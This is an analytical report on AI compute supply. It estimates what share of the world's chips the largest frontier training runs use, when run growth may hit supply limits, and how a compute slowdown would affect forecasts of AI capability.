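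An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), estimated how many chips would be available for training in 2030. *Supply Capacity Model* gives the study's range as 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 100 million. That median now looks low. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2027 and then slow to 1.7-fold growth a year, as Dean's assumptions about wafers and chip efficiency imply, chipmakers would still have sold about 900 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. A ninth of those would be enough to match the median.

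*Supply Capacity Model* projects furthest ahead, to 2040, but it was produced by an automated pipeline and has not been reviewed. For each year, it calculates how many chips the world could have under each of four limits (production, spending, power and data centres) and takes the lowest number. Spending gives the lowest number until 2036. The project's two pages give different totals for 2030 (1.35 × 10^30 and 1.84 × 10^30 FLOP), so the table shows a range for the model's growth rates.

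Several of its inputs were out of date within months. It puts the supply available in 2026 at 18 million H100-equivalents, fewer than chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. It puts capital expenditure in 2030 at $1.5 trillion, which TrendForce expects in 2027. It also uses Epoch AI's median for chips available for training to estimate the world's entire stock, so its 2030 projection is much too low if inference keeps using a large share of the supply.

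A companion analysis, *Allocation Layer* (2026), projects that the largest training run's share of the world's compute will fall from 3.5% in 2024 to 0.4% in 2040. This decline is an assumption, because the analysis calculates the share by multiplying four fractions and its inputs set all four to fall. One of them, the largest run's share of frontier developers' training compute, drops from 20% to 5%. The 2024 figure is also wrong, because it implies a run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than ten times as large as any publicly estimated run of that year and about 1.5 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

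## How much of the supply one run can claim

*Allocation Layer* assumed its four fractions, but multiplying fractions is a good way to estimate a run's share if each one comes from evidence:

frontier-run share ≈ developer's share of the world's chips × part it gives to R&D × part of its R&D chips that the run occupies × fraction of the year the run lasts

The last two factors are easy to count twice. A run that occupies 40% of a developer's R&D chips for a quarter of the year uses 10% of the year's R&D compute. If a source reports that final runs accounted for 10% of a year's R&D spending, that figure already reflects the length of the runs.

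By this method and by direct division, the record runs since 2022 each used somewhere between 0.3% and 1.7% of a year's supply.

### Who uses the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large US developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

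| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

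The five add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. Epoch AI concludes that they probably had less than half of the world's compute. Some of the rest went to smaller language-model companies and to systems that recommend posts and advertisements, generate images or do biology.

The estimate for OpenAI is the best documented, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from the power. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt can run about 690. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that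 OpenAI's purchases each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, and gets an average of roughly 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

OpenAI's spending gives a second estimate. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which would rent 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the going price of a chip-hour. This is very close to the first estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving about 510,000 from spending and 380,000 from power.

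Epoch AI had to base its estimate for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power. A rival's estimate is weak evidence, and the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, although its reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. But Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had around 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is believable.

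The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommender systems. Outside analysts estimated that Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025. Because companies divide their chips this way, owning the most chips doesn't give a company the largest training runs.

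### R&D or customers

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Its cloud computing spending had a similar split. R&D accounted for about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion spent in 2024 (74%) and a projected $9 billion of $16.3 billion in 2025 (55%).

For other companies, Epoch AI compiled these figures from press reports and stock-market filings:

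| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic row is the least certain, because Epoch AI derived the inference cost from a reported profit margin. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers with much less revenue and therefore far fewer customers. A company with few users doesn't have many chips, but it can use nearly all of them for research. As it grows, inference takes a larger share.

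### Experiments and final runs

Most R&D compute does not go into final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating synthetic data and other work.

The 10% covers the several models that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, so a single run took less. Epoch AI left out "derisking runs", the trial runs that developers make to prepare for a large one. Adding them would raise the figure, but they aren't part of a model's training compute.

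Developers spend so much on experiments because a failed large run is expensive. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* says the company runs experiments to reduce uncertainty before it commits compute to a large run. A developer that skipped them could make its next run bigger, but would know less about how to train the model.

Anthropic's case is more extreme. The company has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. If it gave 60% of its chips to R&D at the end of 2025, those chips could have performed 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Training even a dozen such models would use only a small part of a year's R&D compute.

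In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish some of its own data. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that the public should be able to follow, partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, as Wheatley reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). For 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute and research led by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These percentages divide R&D compute by the purpose of the work and by who leads it, but don't separate final runs from experiments. One week would also be a poor guide to that split, since a developer may or may not have a large run under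 way.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish a fuller breakdown every two weeks and have an outside auditor check it. Their made-up example of the format assigns 64% of a company's compute to research that makes AI more capable, 19% to serving customers, 7% to idle chips and the rest to smaller categories. This format would put final runs and experiments in the same category, so outsiders would still have to guess the third factor in the product.

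Final runs took about 7% of all OpenAI's compute in 2024 (10% of 74%), but that share could rise. In his 2025 forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean expected a leading developer to eventually use about 20% of all its compute for training runs, 35% for experiments and 20% for generating synthetic data.

### Two runs worked through

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2024, spending can stand in for the last two factors. OpenAI had about 8% of the world's working chips that year on average and gave 74% of its compute to R&D. A pretraining cost of about $200 million is 4% of the R&D total:

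8% × 74% × 4% ≈ 0.24%

Published estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are 0.2% to 0.7% of the 2024 supply, so the product falls at the low end of that range. By the same method, all of OpenAI's final training runs that year come to about 0.6%.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The GPUs were Grace Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.53 H100s, so the run used roughly 253,000 H100-equivalents. *GPT 6*, a log of statements about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying in March 2026 that the company was training its next model at the first site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI puts that site at 250,000 H100-equivalents in the same month, which fits the estimate from the chip count.

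At 40% utilisation, 253,000 H100-equivalents would need about 109 days to perform the estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 0.30 of a year. OpenAI started 2026 with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the 16 million then working. If it kept giving half of them to R&D, GPT-6 Astra occupied 29% of its R&D chips:

11% × 50% × 29% × 0.30 ≈ 0.5%

That figure is based on the number of chips working at the start of 2026. The average for the whole year was 27 million, which lowers the run's share of the year's chip-hours to about 0.3%.

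### The share of each record run

The direct calculation divides a run's FLOP by what the world's chips could have delivered in the same year. This again assumes that chips are in use 80% of the time at 40% utilisation and start work one quarter after their sale. One H100-equivalent then delivers almost exactly 10^22 FLOP a year. Each run counts towards the year when most of its training probably took place, so GPT-4 belongs to 2022 and Grok 3 to 2024.

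| Model | Year | Average working stock (H100-equivalents) | Supply | Training compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.05 million | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.06% |
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 0.28 million | 2.8 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 | 0.7% |
| Grok 3 | 2024 | 2.7 million | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.5–4.6 × 10^26 | 1.3–1.7% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 9.5 million | 9.5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 | 0.5% |
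| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 27 million | 2.7 × 10^29 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 0.35% |

The stock figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the sales estimates and projections already described. The 2024 figure is the average stock during that year, when it grew from about 1.2 million to 5 million.

The figures for 2020 and 2022 are rougher. Nvidia sold about 290,000 H100-equivalents in 2022. If its stock had been growing 2.3-fold a year, the total sold by the end of 2022 was 1.77 times that year's sales, or 510,000. Allowing for installation and averaging over the year gives 280,000, and going back two more years at the same rate gives 53,000 for 2020. Working backwards from the stock at the end of 2023 would give about 50% more chips for 2022 and lower GPT-4's share to 0.5%. The totals for both years omit Google's TPUs, which makes the shares look too high. But utilisation was probably lower in 2020, so the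 world's chips could deliver less than the table assumes, and GPT-3's true share may have been closer to 0.1%.

The assumptions about idle time and utilisation affect the level of the share more than its trend. If chips are in use 60–90% of the time at 30–50% utilisation, GPT-6 Astra's share is between 0.25% and 0.6%. The shares in the other rows would change by about the same factor.

### Has the share kept rising?

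The record training run's share of the total compute supply rose about 12-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, roughly doubled again by Grok 3, and has fallen since. The supply grew tenfold every two years from 2022 to 2026, or about 3.2-fold a year, a period that includes the surge in sales after ChatGPT. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the compute used in the record run grew 47-fold, while the supply grew almost 100-fold.

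Part of the drop from Grok 3 to Grok 4 comes from using calendar years. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but the table compares it with a supply that includes chips installed later that year. The fall is smaller, but still present, when each model is compared with the supply over the twelve months before its release. Grok 4's share is then about 1% and GPT-6 Astra's is about 0.5%.

The data can't be used to tell whether the largest run's share of supply has levelled off since GPT-4 or halved. To match GPT-4's 0.7%, the 2026 record run would have had to use 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. An error of that size, or an undisclosed run, is quite possible.

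The estimates rule out a steady yearly doubling in the largest run's share of supply. If runs had grown fivefold a year and supply 2.5-fold, the share would have doubled four times from GPT-4's level by 2026, to about 11%. A run that used 11% of the 2026 supply would need 3 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 30 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Even the largest data centre of November 2026 would take about 20 months to complete it. The headline growth rates together imply a rising share, but most of that rise happened before 2023.

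The runs that produce many of the best models use much less of the supply. A Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 used less than 0.04% of that year's total.

### What the largest site could train

Most large runs need chips that can exchange data quickly, so the size of a single site limits them. In three months at 40% utilisation, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, the largest site, could perform:

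1.5 million × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP

That is five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, nine times Grok 4 and more than 200 times GPT-4, but only 1.7% of the world's supply in 2026. The run could be twice as large with 8-bit arithmetic. Without that change, losing a tenth of the time to failures would reduce it to 4.2 × 10^27.

The next table applies the same calculation to other sites in Epoch AI's data. Except for Colossus 2, figures for June and later are projections Epoch AI made around the middle of the year.

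| Site | Users | H100-equivalents | Three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1.5 million | 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Meta Prometheus, October | Meta | 1.0 million | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene, November | OpenAI | 1.0 million | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle, June | Anthropic | 0.82 million | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, June | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0.74 million | 2.3 × 10^27 |
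| Google Pryor (North), May | Google DeepMind | 0.31 million | 1.0 × 10^27 |

At least four companies could therefore train a model more than twice the size of GPT-6 Astra at one site in three months, if they used the whole site for it. That is doubtful for Colossus 2, since SpaceXAI shares it with paying customers. OpenAI seems best placed to do a larger run. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after GPT-6 Astra. If these are also Grace Blackwell chips, they amount to about a million H100-equivalents, the size Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach in November.

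The largest site has held a fairly steady share of the world's working chips, about 3% at the end of 2025 and about 4% in November 2026. At that share, a run that used the whole site for three months would take around 1% of the world's chip-hours for a year. A run of 8.6 months, the longest that made economic sense in Epoch AI's estimate, would take about 3%.

### Training across several sites

A developer can use more compute than one site holds by connecting several sites, much as OpenAI connected several clusters for GPT-4.5. Usually, each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each batch, the sites exchange and average their calculated parameter changes, then all apply the same update.

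One set of changes to a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending it in ten seconds requires 1.6 terabits per second, which a modern long-distance fibre can carry. Distance adds little delay, because light crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds and a training step takes seconds.

The harder problem is synchronizing the sites. All of them must wait for the slowest, and a failure at one can hold up the others. Adding chips also divides each batch of text among more of them, so each chip has less to do between data exchanges unless the batch grows. As the batch grows, the extra text eventually improves each update very little, and some of the added compute is wasted.

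Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Most of the work is running copies of the model to generate attempts at problems, which each site can do independently. A site only has to send back the text and its scores, which are tiny compared with 2 terabytes, and occasionally receive new parameters. As developers devote a larger share of a run to reinforcement learning, the size of the largest site matters less.

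How much would connecting sites add? The answer depends on how a developer has spread its chips. These totals add up the sites where Epoch AI lists each developer as a user, at their expected size in late 2026:

| Developer | Largest site it uses alone | All listed sites | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.0 million H100-equivalents | 2.5 million | 2.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.31 million | 2.4 million | 8× |
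| Anthropic | 0.82 million | 1.8 million | 2.2× |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 1.8 million | 1.8× |

These figures are upper limits. Microsoft also uses more than half of the capacity counted for OpenAI, and Google's sites serve the rest of the company as well as DeepMind. The Anthropic figure leaves out Colossus 2 and one other site that it shares, but Anthropic's sites have different kinds of chip, which makes it harder to run one job across them.

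If OpenAI could use all 2.5 million for three months, it could train a model with about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3% of the 2026 supply. Connecting sites helps Google most, because it has built many medium-sized data centres instead of one very large one.

### Why the ceiling is a few per cent

Even 3% would require OpenAI to stop serving users from those sites. The next table starts with GPT-6 Astra and raises one or two factors at a time. It shows each run's share of the chip-hours that the chips working at the start of 2026 could supply in a year.

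| Case | Developer's share | R&D part | Run's part of R&D chips | Fraction of year | Run's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 50% | 29% | 0.30 | 0.5% |
| Half of the R&D chips for six months | 11% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.4% |
| All of the R&D chips for 8.6 months | 11% | 50% | 100% | 0.72 | 4% |
| Every chip the developer has, at the high estimate of its share | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0.72 | 11% |

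No company would deliberately approach the limit in the last row, because OpenAI would have to shut down ChatGPT and stop all other research for most of a year. In the third row, OpenAI would keep serving customers but still stop every experiment, including those that would prepare the next model. The practical maximum for a developer of OpenAI's size at the start of 2026 looks to be roughly the second row, between 1% and 2%. Grok 3 probably reached about that level, when xAI was a young company with few users and one very large data centre.

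Demand for inference makes even that expensive. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Emberson and Sevilla found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. xAI had built Colossus 1 for its own models, and by renting it out showed that it expected to earn more from another developer than from using the chips for its own training runs.

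Developers' shares of spending can also shift quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on cloud computing in all of 2025, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Several developers are bidding for the same chips, so none can easily get enough for a run far larger than the others'. A merger, a government project or one developer's commercial success could change that, which would raise the first factor in the product for the largest possible run.

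## What happens when training runs can no longer outgrow supply

If training runs keep growing faster than the world's supply of compute, they will eventually take up the largest share that a developer can afford to give them. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. Each year, a run's share is multiplied by run growth ÷ supply growth, so after T years:

maximum share = present share × (run growth ÷ supply growth)^T

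Taking logarithms gives the time until runs reach the ceiling:

T = ln (maximum share ÷ present share) ÷ ln (run growth ÷ supply growth)

The table starts from 0.35%, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

| Run growth per year | Supply growth per year | Years to 1% | Years to 5% | Years to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.5× | 5.8 | 14.6 | 22.2 |
| 3× | 2× | 2.6 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 2.2 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
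| 4× | 2× | 1.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 5× | 2× | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The ceiling matters about as much as the growth rates. Raising it from 1% to 20% makes every wait 3.9 times as long. The slowest pair of growth rates gives a wait five times as long as the fastest pair, but most of that difference comes from the top row, where runs barely outgrow supply. Among the other five rows, the longest wait is 2.3 times the shortest.

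A ceiling of 1% is close to what a developer of OpenAI's size could reach at the start of 2026 without giving up most of its other work. A developer could reach 5% if it had 40% of the world's chips, gave half of them to R&D, and used half of those for a six-month run. To reach 20%, that developer would also have to stop its experiments and turn away many of its users, so this ceiling better describes a near-monopoly or a government project.

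The longest waits in the table are unrealistic as forecasts because supply can't grow 2.5-fold a year for that long. At that rate, it would grow more than 600,000-fold in 14.6 years. Even over 5.7 years, annual spending would have to rise from about $1 trillion to $20 trillion if price-performance improved 49% a year. Supply growth would probably slow before then, and runs that kept growing at the same rate would reach the ceiling sooner. For example, if supply grew 2.5-fold a year for two years and 1.7-fold a year after that, runs growing fourfold a year would reach 5% in four years instead of 5.7.

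The formula gives no date if training runs grow no faster than supply, which is roughly what has happened since GPT-4. The formula applies only if the older, faster growth resumes.

### When the leading developers run out of room

A developer can delay reaching the limit on its training runs by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's scenario, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's stock triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, doubling in about 2.5 years and reaching roughly 80% within five.

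Epoch AI called this a naive illustration, and the result is sensitive to how fast the stock grows. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would reach 80% in three years. The limit would also come sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI expanded at the same pace, because the five developers already had roughly 40–50% of the total.

Recent spending is fairly close to the scenario. You found that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

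If prices per H100-equivalent stayed constant, these rates would increase the two companies' combined compute about 3.4-fold a year, weighted by each company's compute at the end of 2025. The stock of AI compute is on course to grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, so the companies' share of it would rise about 1.26-fold, compared with 1.33-fold in the scenario. About three-quarters of the increase would go to Anthropic.

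Compute prices have varied, however. Of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent in the third quarter, $5 billion went to short-term capacity, which cost much more than the same compute under multi-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If the premium was 50%, the total would have been about $8.2 billion with only multi-year contracts. Newer chips, by contrast, provide more compute per dollar.

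The companies' plans suggest that growth will continue, though perhaps more slowly. OpenAI has forecast internally that its data centres will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the two previous years.

Anthropic told US regulators that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). If its compute spending grew fourfold a year, Anthropic would spend $448 billion in about two years. Spread over the whole period to 2030, that amount implies growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. The company can sign more contracts, so this is closer to a minimum than a forecast, but it hasn't yet committed to anything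 like fourfold growth through 2030.

### What slower growth would do to capability forecasts

Many forecasts extend a past trend in AI capabilities without mentioning compute. If growth in compute produced part of that trend, these forecasts assume that compute will keep growing at the old rate.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. This is the length of the longest software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given success rate, measured by the time they take a human. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

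In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may become harder to find. If experiments and training runs grow at the same rate, this leads to a simple result:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of R&D compute

Both growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so twofold growth a year is half the rate of fourfold growth. If R&D compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, the horizon would take 14 months to double instead of seven. At 2.5-fold growth, it would take between ten and eleven months.

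The paper applies this to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since the models in each family use the same algorithms. Ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. But they tested only two families and inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the delay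 for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

The forecast depends on a developer's total R&D compute, so a slowdown in that total matters more than a limit on the size of single runs. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A developer whose runs stopped outgrowing supply could still expand its experiments, as long as it kept acquiring chips faster than everyone else. Alternatively, a developer could keep its runs growing for a while by giving them a larger share of its chips, as Epoch AI expected in 2025.

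### How much can better algorithms make up for?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and modelled it as:

capability = k × ln (training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Across three families of Llama models, k averaged 0.168. For frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold, a year.

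Capabilities at the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, so about 0.3 of that would continue even if training compute stopped growing. This estimate is very uncertain. The estimated compute saving ranges from nothing to 50-fold a year, depending on which Llama family is used to determine k. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a 3.5-fold saving from their time-horizon data, with an interval from about 2 to 37.

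The capability score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two papers' results are directly comparable. The next table shows how fast capabilities would improve after a slowdown, as a percentage of the pace when compute grows fourfold a year.

| New growth in compute | If algorithms keep improving at the same rate | If algorithms slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|
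| 4× (no slowdown) | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5× | 85% | 66% |
| 2× | 78% | 50% |
| None | 56% | Falls towards 0% |

The middle column uses estimates from Ho and colleagues, and the last uses the model from Whitfill and colleagues. Most disagreement about a compute slowdown is over which column is more accurate.

Recent progress seems to fit the middle column best. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP, so larger training runs can't explain these gains.

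But the developers' R&D compute was growing quickly throughout this period, so these gains don't show how fast algorithms would improve if compute for experiments stopped growing quickly. Nobody has yet seen that happen at a leading developer.

### Do new algorithms depend on more compute?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration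 over the next year.

If AI can do much of the research, algorithms could keep improving even when compute grows slowly. However, the estimated acceleration is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

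Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

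Labour here includes work done by AI. With compute held fixed, doubling labour speeds up progress 1.46-fold, and doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour. Once Tadepalli accounts for the growth in R&D compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because most R&D compute goes to experiments.

AI systems that do research also need chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If that continued, the agents would compete with experiments for compute.

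Algorithmic progress might also slow because some algorithms only become useful in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If runs stopped growing, new methods of this kind would help less than past ones did.

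Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company triples its training compute in a year and measures a threefold gain in efficiency. At the original run size, the gain would still have been 2.5-fold. These numbers only illustrate the argument, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to test it. Training compute would also keep growing after convergence, though more slowly, so the loss should be smaller than if growth stopped.

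Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency gains directly by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

This is much less than sixfold, but the experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP per model and left out reinforcement learning. Patel and Han think the main benefit of better designs was to make larger runs possible, which their experiments could not measure. That benefit would be worth less if runs grew more slowly. The gains from data could also run out, since the internet has a limited amount of text and Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. But they cite Greenblatt's observation that AI researchers could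 test many improvements to data automatically, which might speed up that part of the work.

### Could supply grow enough to avoid a slowdown?

The supply of compute would keep growing even if spending on chips stayed flat, because developers would add new chips to the ones they already had, and each dollar would buy more computing speed. The table assumes that spending stays at its 2026 level and price-performance improves 40% a year. It starts from the 53 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers will have sold by the end of 2026 if the current trend continues.

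| Year | New compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 46 | 99 | 1.9× |
| 2028 | 65 | 164 | 1.7× |
| 2029 | 91 | 254 | 1.6× |
| 2030 | 127 | 381 | 1.5× |

Retiring old hardware would lower the later figures, but the world would still have several times as much compute by 2030 if spending stayed flat. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect AI progress to hit a "wall" when the leading developers' training runs can no longer grow faster than the total supply of compute. Companies could also keep training new models with the compute they already had.

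Once training runs can no longer grow faster than the total supply of AI compute, the leading developers could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if worldwide spending on AI compute more than doubled annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

The case that economic growth will accelerate rests mostly on economic models such as GATE, in which the gains from automation pay for more compute. Some evidence suggests that customers will pay for AI. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Rubio-Licht. But one company's revenue can rise quickly without the whole economy growing faster, because customers may spend less on other things. Even if growth did accelerate, a boom that began in 2028 would not produce chips from new factories until about 2032.
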